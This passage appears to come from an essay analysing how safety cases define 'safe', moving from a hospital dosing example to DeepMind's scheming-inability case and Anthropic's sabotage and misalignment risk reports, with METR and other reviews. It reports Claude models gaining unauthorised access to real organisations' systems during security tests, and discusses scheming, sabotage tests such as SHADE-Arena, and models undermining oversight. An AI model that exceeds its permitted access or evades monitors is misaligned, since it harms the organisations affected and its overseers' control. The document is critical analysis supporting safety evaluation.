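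Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a law that implements the international treaty on chemical weapons. The law defines a chemical weapon as, in essence, any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless someone has it for a peaceful purpose. Bond's chemicals fitted that definition, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the law did not cover what she had done, because no ordinary speaker would say she had used a chemical weapon. Under the literal definition, he reasoned, a parent who thought about poisoning the goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. He thought judges could consider a defined term's ordinary meaning when there was "dissonance" between that meaning and the definition.

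Justice Scalia and two colleagues agreed that Bond should win, but on constitutional grounds. They thought the definition clearly covered her conduct. Scalia wrote that if ordinary meaning could override a clear definition, "there would hardly be any use in providing a definition".

The majority in *Bond* relied on the treaty's purpose and on a presumption that Congress leaves local crimes to the states, as well as on ordinary meaning. Dorf (2014), in *Hate Crimes, Chemical Weapons, and the Persistence of Ordinary Language Concepts*, defends the idea that a law's purpose can reveal an ambiguity that its words alone do not, but doubts that purpose is enough to overcome the definition in this law. The majority called the case exceptional, but *The Court and Overcriminalization* describes it as part of a wider pattern in which the court finds a key term ambiguous because the government's reading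 of a phrase differs from its everyday meaning.

For a safety case, Scalia's rule is the better one for checking whether the evidence supports the claim. A reviewer who ignored the hospital's definition would be testing a claim that the hospital never made. But the majority was right that stretching a word too far causes problems. A definition that counts vinegar as a chemical weapon is a poor guide to whom the government should prosecute. Likewise, a hospital choosing a system gets little help from a definition of "safe" that includes systems that leak medical records. The reviewer can accept that the system meets the definition and still object to calling it "safe".

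### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use a different word. If the hospital's main claim is that its letters "meet the dosing standard", few people will infer anything about allergies or privacy. A term such as "dose-safe" would be less effective, because readers could easily drop "dose". However, other people may insist on the old word. British defence contractors must show that a system is "safe for a given application", and a patient will still ask whether the letters are safe.

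The hospital can also put the numbers in the claim. "Fewer than one reviewed letter in 10,000 contains a serious dosing error, or about four a year at this hospital" is longer than "the letters are safe", but readers don't have to look anything up. In the climate experiments, numbers in the sentence helped readers much more than a table elsewhere did.

Budescu recommends giving a range with every probability word, and a narrower one when the evidence allows it. Similarly, if the hospital had 300,000 clean letters instead of 30,000, it should report a limit of about one in 100,000 and not just repeat that the system is "safe".

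Precise numbers are of little use if the event is vague. In the 2009 experiment, people interpreted "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues thought this might be because the first event was less clearly defined, though the two also differ in other ways. They advise authors to define the event first, as the hospital must with its borderline letters, and then state its probability.

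It may be best to give the numbers without the word "safe". Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) told people about the risks of a cancer treatment, using either numbers alone, such as "up to 1 in 10", or numbers with a word such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that also saw the word did so by much more. "Safe" would presumably have the opposite effect, leading people to expect no serious errors even when the stated number is four a year.

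The author has to argue separately that the definition suits the decision, because neither a new word nor a number justifies the step from the claim to the decision. The hospital would need to explain why it chose one in 10,000, who accepted that figure on behalf of patients, and how it dealt with the harms the definition leaves out. For example, another team may have tested for privacy leaks, or the software may copy allergies directly from the patient's record so that the model cannot omit them. If the hospital cannot explain how it dealt with a harm, it should widen the definition or do more work before it deploys the system.

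This remedy is the most demanding, and the only one that deals with the gap itself. The hospital should combine it with a main claim that gives the number and avoids the word "safe". If a regulator requires the word, the hospital can reserve it for the conclusion of the separate argument, where the hospital has to defend everything readers will take "safe" to mean.

### Defining one's way to success

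If authors may define "safe" themselves, they can choose a meaning that their evidence already supports. A hospital could define a safe system as one that has passed the hospital's safety tests, and then truthfully say that its system is safe. Greenwell and colleagues classify this as circular reasoning, which includes defining a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true.

Circular definitions are fairly easy to spot, but lenient ones are harder. Suppose the test of 30,000 letters had found no wrong doses but 90 missing allergies. If the hospital then defined "safe" in terms of doses and left the allergies out of its report, the definition would look sensible and every sentence in the safety case would be true. The project team might do this without intending to deceive anyone, because they sincerely believed that doses had always been the main concern or that a later update would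 fix the missing allergies. Greenwell and colleagues left deliberately deceptive fallacies out of their list because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain them, which may be too generous to an author who wants to deploy the system.

Forbidding authors to define "safe" would make matters worse, because an author who leaves the word undefined can change its meaning whenever someone objects. A stated definition stays fixed, but it protects readers only if critics read it and know enough about the system to notice what it leaves out.

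The hospital can make the trick harder by fixing the definition before the test and dating the document. It should also publish all the test results, including those that the definition makes irrelevant, so that the 90 missing allergies appear in the report however it defines "safe". People who do not gain from deployment, such as a patients' group or a pharmacist from another hospital, should approve the definition.

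Reviewers can also test the definition by trying to describe a system that meets it but that nobody would want to use. The hospital's definition quickly fails this test, because a system that left out every allergy would meet it. The same test works for any other term that is central to an argument, such as "severe harm" or "misalignment". It will miss harms that none of the reviewers has thought of, so the hospital should also invite people who receive the letters, including family doctors and patients.

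## How published AI safety cases define their terms

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published arguments that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. DeepMind left a key term in its main claim undefined. Anthropic's definitions became more detailed over time, but changes in those definitions and in scope make its ratings from different dates hard to compare.

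### DeepMind's claim that a model cannot scheme

In its 2025 safety case, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own). Because this claim is about a missing ability, DeepMind did not have to prove that the model's goals are good, which would be harder. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an argument with roughly this form:

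1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and of the setting it runs in).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument is valid because a model that needs two abilities cannot succeed if it lacks either one. DeepMind supported line 1 by citing other researchers and its own threat analysis. It supported line 2 with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. None of the leading models it tested reached a level it found concerning in either ability.

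Line 2 is easier to support than a claim that the model lacks both abilities, but perhaps not by much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If they were independent, the chance that it has both would be 1%. But a model that is good at one difficult kind of reasoning is often good at others, and if the two abilities always came together, the chance would be 10%.

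"Situational awareness" must also mean the same thing in both lines. DeepMind held that a scheming model would need at least "basic" situational awareness. If the tests ruled out only an advanced form, a model could fail them all and still have the basic form. The external reviewers found that the sources DeepMind cited for the "basic" requirement supported only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

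The requirement for top human stealth rests on a comparison with employees. DeepMind took as a premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind asserted that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. They called this an intuitive analogy.

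The counterexamples, the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures, weaken DeepMind's premise but don't refute it. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could object that they prove nothing about scheming. They do show that a single faulty change can get through ordinary checks and cause enormous losses, so a scheming model might need less stealth than DeepMind assumed. However, companies make huge numbers of changes that do no such damage, and causing a disaster on purpose may be harder than causing one by accident.

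### From failing a task to lacking an ability

DeepMind's claim is about what the model is able to do, so supporting it with a record of what the model did in an evaluation requires at least three more premises: that causing real harm would take at least as much ability as the test tasks, that the testers gave the model suitable instructions and tools, and that the model tried to complete the tasks. If causing real harm is easier than the tasks, a model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

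The reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the stealth of a top human. A model without this ability would always fail a test, and a model with it would fail 20% of the time because testers sometimes give poor instructions. After one failure, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 17%. A second failure on an independent test would lower it to about 4%. But if the same poor instructions caused both failures, the second adds no evidence, and the chance stays at about 17%. So eleven tests may provide much less evidence than eleven independent tests would.

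The 20% here is invented, and real reviewers would find such a figure hard to estimate. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence this way found that it made them examine the tests from several angles, but they did not find the figures directly useful.

The reviewers also could not tell whether "AI model" in the claim meant the language model alone or included the software around it, such as long-term memory, access to tools and guardrails. Memory and tools could give the deployed system abilities that the tested one lacked, while guardrails could make it less dangerous.

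DeepMind's safety framework has separate tests for misuse, the ability to do machine learning research, and misalignment. These leave out harm from combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case covered such combinations or harm from mistakes. They noted that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm too.

An inability claim also goes out of date. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro lets a negative result cover other models developed before the next regular tests. But DeepMind is trying to improve some of the abilities it describes as missing in its safety case, because an assistant that understands its situation is more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

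The reviewers could not find out whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or published it only as research. Their objections are more serious if the argument was used for deployment, because whoever approves a deployment needs to know what the system is and who will use it. A research sketch can leave both vague. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning and some possible objections more explicitly than most developers do, and for releasing its evaluations so that others could use them.

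The tests support the narrower claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly at these tasks in the configuration DeepMind tested. Whether this poor performance makes severe harm impossible depends on the premises about stealth, situational awareness and the deployed system.

### Anthropic's "very low" risk

Anthropic's reports make a claim about the level of risk without ruling out harm. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that its model Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions would contribute greatly to a later catastrophe, and rated that risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the report was a trial run for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose.

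The report's scope was fairly precise. It covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It excluded sycophancy, writing code that passes a test without solving the problem, and catastrophes in which people who intended harm played a central role.

"Very low" was less precise, because Anthropic gave no probability for it. Anthropic thought the routes to catastrophe were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one. Readers therefore had to choose their own, as Budescu's volunteers did for the likelihood terms in climate reports.

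The wording of the claim also varies within a few paragraphs of the introduction to Anthropic's report. It first argues that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of sabotage, then calls their contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", and then refers to evidence suggesting that they "do not pose a catastrophic risk". The first two statements can both be true, but the third, taken literally, conflicts with the second, because a small risk of catastrophe is still a catastrophic risk. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, reviewed the report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) treated "very low but not negligible" as meaning that the models pose no *significant* risk.

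Anthropic supported its rating with three claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes without help.
- It could not reliably hide what it was doing during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The evidence for the second claim included SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must complete without being caught. When Opus 4 used its extended reasoning mode, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic acknowledged that its testing might not have drawn out the model's full ability.

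So in part of this argument Anthropic, like DeepMind, inferred from a model's failure on particular tasks that it lacked an ability. But Anthropic did not consider the three claims sufficient on their own. It also relied on monitoring, security measures and the model's similarity to earlier ones, and it examined nine possible routes to catastrophe individually. It found its evidence less reassuring about single harmful actions than about long plans, because a model needs less reliability to carry out a single action.

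In the report, Anthropic cited some of Opus 4's mistakes as signs that it could not carry out a complex plan. The model sometimes got sums with two- or three-digit numbers wrong, and sometimes tried to use functions that did not exist in common programming libraries. These mistakes are reassuring about sabotage, but they would worry a hospital, because a model that gets simple sums wrong should not be calculating doses.

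### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic returned to the subject in February 2026 with its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and a wider *Risk Report* (2026). In August it published a new edition, also titled *Risk Report* (2026). Over that period it raised its rating for this type of risk from "very low" to "low".

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. But it described the category as covering "smaller hazards" than biological weapons, although Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophe in both cases. Someone who read only the article could easily conclude that there was a low risk of fairly minor harm.

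In the incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have got online. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

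The August report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use. Its argument about misalignment leads to a risk rating of "very low", but Anthropic reports "low" because it has become less certain of the argument.

A developer's doubts about its own reasoning belong in the rating because uncertainty can raise a small risk considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic were 95% sure of an argument that put the risk of catastrophe at one in 10,000, and thought the risk would be one in 100 if the argument was wrong. The overall risk would be about one in 1,700, six times the figure in the argument, and most of it would come from the possibility that the argument was wrong.

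### What Anthropic means by "misalignment"

In August, Anthropic defined misalignment as a hidden property of "a specific computation" that a model carries out in a particular context. Such a computation counts as misaligned if it meets two conditions:

1. A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it "unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or inconsistent with the model's constitution". The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave.
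2. It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

This definition applies to a model's internal computation on a particular occasion, not to the model as a whole. If a model secretly intends to spoil research, that computation can count as misaligned even if its output looks harmless. The reasonable person may need tools for reading the model's internal workings that do not exist yet.

That is a sensible way to define deception, because successful deception might otherwise fall outside the definition. But evaluations mostly record what models write and do, so Anthropic needs a further argument that misaligned computations would leave visible signs. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which it explains as the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Anthropic acknowledges that several other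 claims would fail if this one were false.

The report then divides misalignment into three types:

- *Known* misalignment is a type and degree that Anthropic has reason to think probably exists.
- *Unknown pervasive* misalignment is a kind that Anthropic has no such reason to expect, and that would occur across a broad range of inputs. It should therefore have appeared during training or testing.
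- *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment is also unexpected, but would occur only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

For the two unknown types, Anthropic considers only *severe* misalignment, meaning misalignment that could contribute to one of eight listed routes to catastrophe. The routes include tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and undermining decisions in a major government.

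### What follows from the definitions

Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nobody prevents. For misalignment that arises unintentionally and leads to harm by one of the eight routes, the total is a sum:

> covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

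Each of the three risks is then a product:

> risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

The sum holds by definition, because misalignment is either known or unknown, and Anthropic counts all unknown misalignment as either pervasive or context-dependent. The sum can omit misalignment that is not severe because, by definition, it cannot contribute to the eight routes.

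The product holds by definition too, as long as the last factor is a share of harm and not of incidents. Suppose a model would cause ten harmful incidents. Monitoring prevents nine of them, which would have done one unit of damage each, but misses the tenth, which does 91 units. Only 10% of the incidents still happen, but 91% of the harm remains. Evidence that monitoring prevents most incidents is therefore not enough to show that the last factor is small.

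The ratings that go into the formula need evidence:

| Type of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share of harm left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown context-dependent | Expected harm rated low overall | Included in the rating to the left | Low |

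Anthropic bases the "very low" probability of unknown pervasive misalignment on four kinds of evidence. It has found no such misalignment in earlier models. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. It thinks its training is unlikely to have produced a model that behaves well until deployment and badly afterwards. Its own alignment assessment of the new models found no sign of pervasive misalignment. Any of these findings and judgments could be mistaken, even though the formula is necessarily correct.

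Ratings given as words are also hard to multiply. For known misalignment, the formula gives "high × low × low". If "high" means certain and "low" means one tenth of the maximum, the result is one hundredth of the worst case. If "low" means one thousandth, the result is one millionth. Both meanings fit the word "low", but the results differ by a factor of 10,000.

The sum leaves out two further risks. One is harm by a route not on Anthropic's list. Anthropic's claim that the list is sufficient rests largely on careful thought about what else could happen, but failing to think of another route is weak evidence that none exists. The other is misalignment that someone causes deliberately, for example by tampering with training data. Anthropic rates this risk as low because such tampering would be difficult and few people would have a motive to try.

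### Whether the ratings measure the same thing

The ratings in the October 2025 and August 2026 reports cover different sets of harms, so the change from "very low" to "low" does not by itself show that the danger has grown.

The 2025 report excluded catastrophes in which intentional human wrongdoing was central, while the August report includes a separate claim about deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic rates the risk from such misalignment as "low", so the total risk can hardly be "very low", however safe the models are otherwise. Some of the difference between the two ratings could therefore come from counting more harms.

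Other changes work in the opposite direction. The eight routes in the August report omit one of the nine in the 2025 report, a model leaking secrets to sabotage its developer. Anthropic had found this route the hardest to rule out, though also the furthest from direct catastrophe.

Innocent mistakes raise a similar problem. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, that Anthropic excludes sloppy code and "honest mistakes" from its threat model. The definition of misalignment also seems to exclude them. If a model misreads a table and reports the wrong result, a reasonable person who understood what had happened would probably call the computation wrong, but not unethical or clearly objectionable. But if the constitution asks Claude to work carefully, careless work might count as inconsistent with it.

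The comparison with February therefore depends on whether the earlier rating included catastrophes that began with an innocent mistake. If February's "very low" included them and August's "low" does not, then Anthropic has given a higher rating to a narrower set of harms, and the risk from deliberate misbehaviour has risen by more than the change of one word suggests. If both ratings exclude them, this problem does not arise. Anthropic could resolve the question by applying the August definition to the February models and publishing both ratings.

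The change of title could also mislead readers. Anthropic called this threat "Sabotage" in its February risk report and "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. In ordinary English, sabotage is deliberate, so readers would expect the first title to exclude accidents. "Misalignment" sounds broader, and someone who skipped the definitions might assume it covered any failure to do what the developer wanted.

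The security incidents are hard to classify. If Claude believed it was attacking a simulation, its behaviour looks more like an honest mistake than misalignment, but a reasonable person would probably object if it had good evidence that the systems were real and carried on anyway. Even someone who fully understands the situation, as the definition requires, would have to decide how much Claude's beliefs should count.

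### Objections to the definitions

Mowshowitz welcomed the definitions and liked the one for misalignment, but wanted two changes to it. He wanted it to refer to any developer's stated intentions for its model, not just Anthropic's constitution, so that people can apply it to other companies. He also wanted it to require that the reasonable person find the computation unacceptable on reflection, because breaking a rule is sometimes justified.

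The second change would make the definition fairer but harder to apply. Suppose a model breaks a privacy rule to warn someone of a serious danger. The computation could count as misaligned under Anthropic's wording because it was illegal, but under Mowshowitz's wording reviewers would first have to agree on whether the warning justified the breach.

Mowshowitz also doubted the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might misbehave only when it was confident nobody was testing it, or when it had a lot to gain. Such behaviour would be context-dependent but no less dangerous than pervasive misalignment.

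That is a good objection to treating context-dependent misalignment as milder, but the division still helps organise the evidence. As with the hospital's dosing errors, a test that would almost certainly reveal frequent misbehaviour can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model never misbehaved under test conditions, testing it under those conditions could not reveal the problem. Evidence against pervasive misalignment is therefore much easier to obtain, even though context-dependent misalignment may do just as much damage.

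Mowshowitz also argues that "unknown" covers too much, because it includes both problems that nobody has thought of and problems that Anthropic has looked for and believes are absent. Looking for a problem and not finding it gives much more reassurance than never having thought of it.

Anthropic uses "severe" and "high-stakes" to refer to the eight routes to catastrophe it chose. Mowshowitz worried that this encourages readers to treat those examples as the only threats that matter. If a model caused a disaster by another route, the disaster would not count as "severe" under Anthropic's definition, even though everyone affected would call it severe.

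Mowshowitz reports a related point from Nate Soares, who defined "safe" AGI in terms of a billion deaths. An aligned model might carelessly create other AI agents or train a new model, and these could turn out to be misaligned. Mowshowitz counts that carelessness as a failure of competence, so a risk report that excludes competence failures could miss the origin of a catastrophe within its scope.

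Mowshowitz called the sum and the product accounting identities, true but not obviously useful, since nobody knows how to measure the harm from each computation. This undervalues them a little, because to use the formula Anthropic has to state which factor makes each risk small, so readers can see which claim to dispute. Mowshowitz used it this way when objecting to the claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Mowshowitz argued that if misalignment is widespread and nobody has noticed it, nobody is likely to have prevented its effects.

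The August report partly answers these objections in its section on limitations. Anthropic accepts that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. It is also less confident about context-dependent misalignment than about pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic makes such concessions without changing its conclusions. However, Anthropic did change its rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty, and Mowshowitz agreed with the new rating.

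### Agreement for different reasons

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, and the text sometimes changed during review. In March 2026, METR (2026) published one review of the February 11 version of the Opus 4.6 report and another of a version it had received on March 3. In May, METR (2026) again published original and updated reviews, this time of the part of the February risk report that covers automated research. Quotations from these reports should therefore give the version's date as well as the report's title.

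In October, METR reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

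The grounds for the rating matter because some would last longer than others. If the risk is low because of good training and monitoring, the rating might still hold for a more capable model that Anthropic trains and monitors in the same way. But if the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each new model weakens the argument.

Limits on capability are also hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, and wanted more time and evidence to be confident.

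Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This weakens the support for the rating, even if the rating is correct, because a method provides little evidence if it would give almost the same answer whether the risk was low or higher. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the methods give a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is higher. A reader who thought the two equally likely before reading the report should be only about 54% sure afterwards that the risk is low.

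METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made small changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

METR's next review covered the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research, and METR had much more access for it. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

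According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic expects automated research to become a concern once progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic judged that this had not happened yet. METR's two conclusions are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk becomes serious. They also show that "low risk" and "below the threshold" are separate claims, so a developer that has established one still has to argue for the other.

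Anthropic had also changed the wording of this threshold since its previous risk report. Mowshowitz thought the new wording was acceptable but harder to follow, and expected developers to revise or reinterpret a threshold whenever a model crossed it without apparent harm. Mowshowitz accepted that a developer may sometimes have good evidence for relaxing a rule, but thought developers should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when one of their own models is about to cross the threshold.
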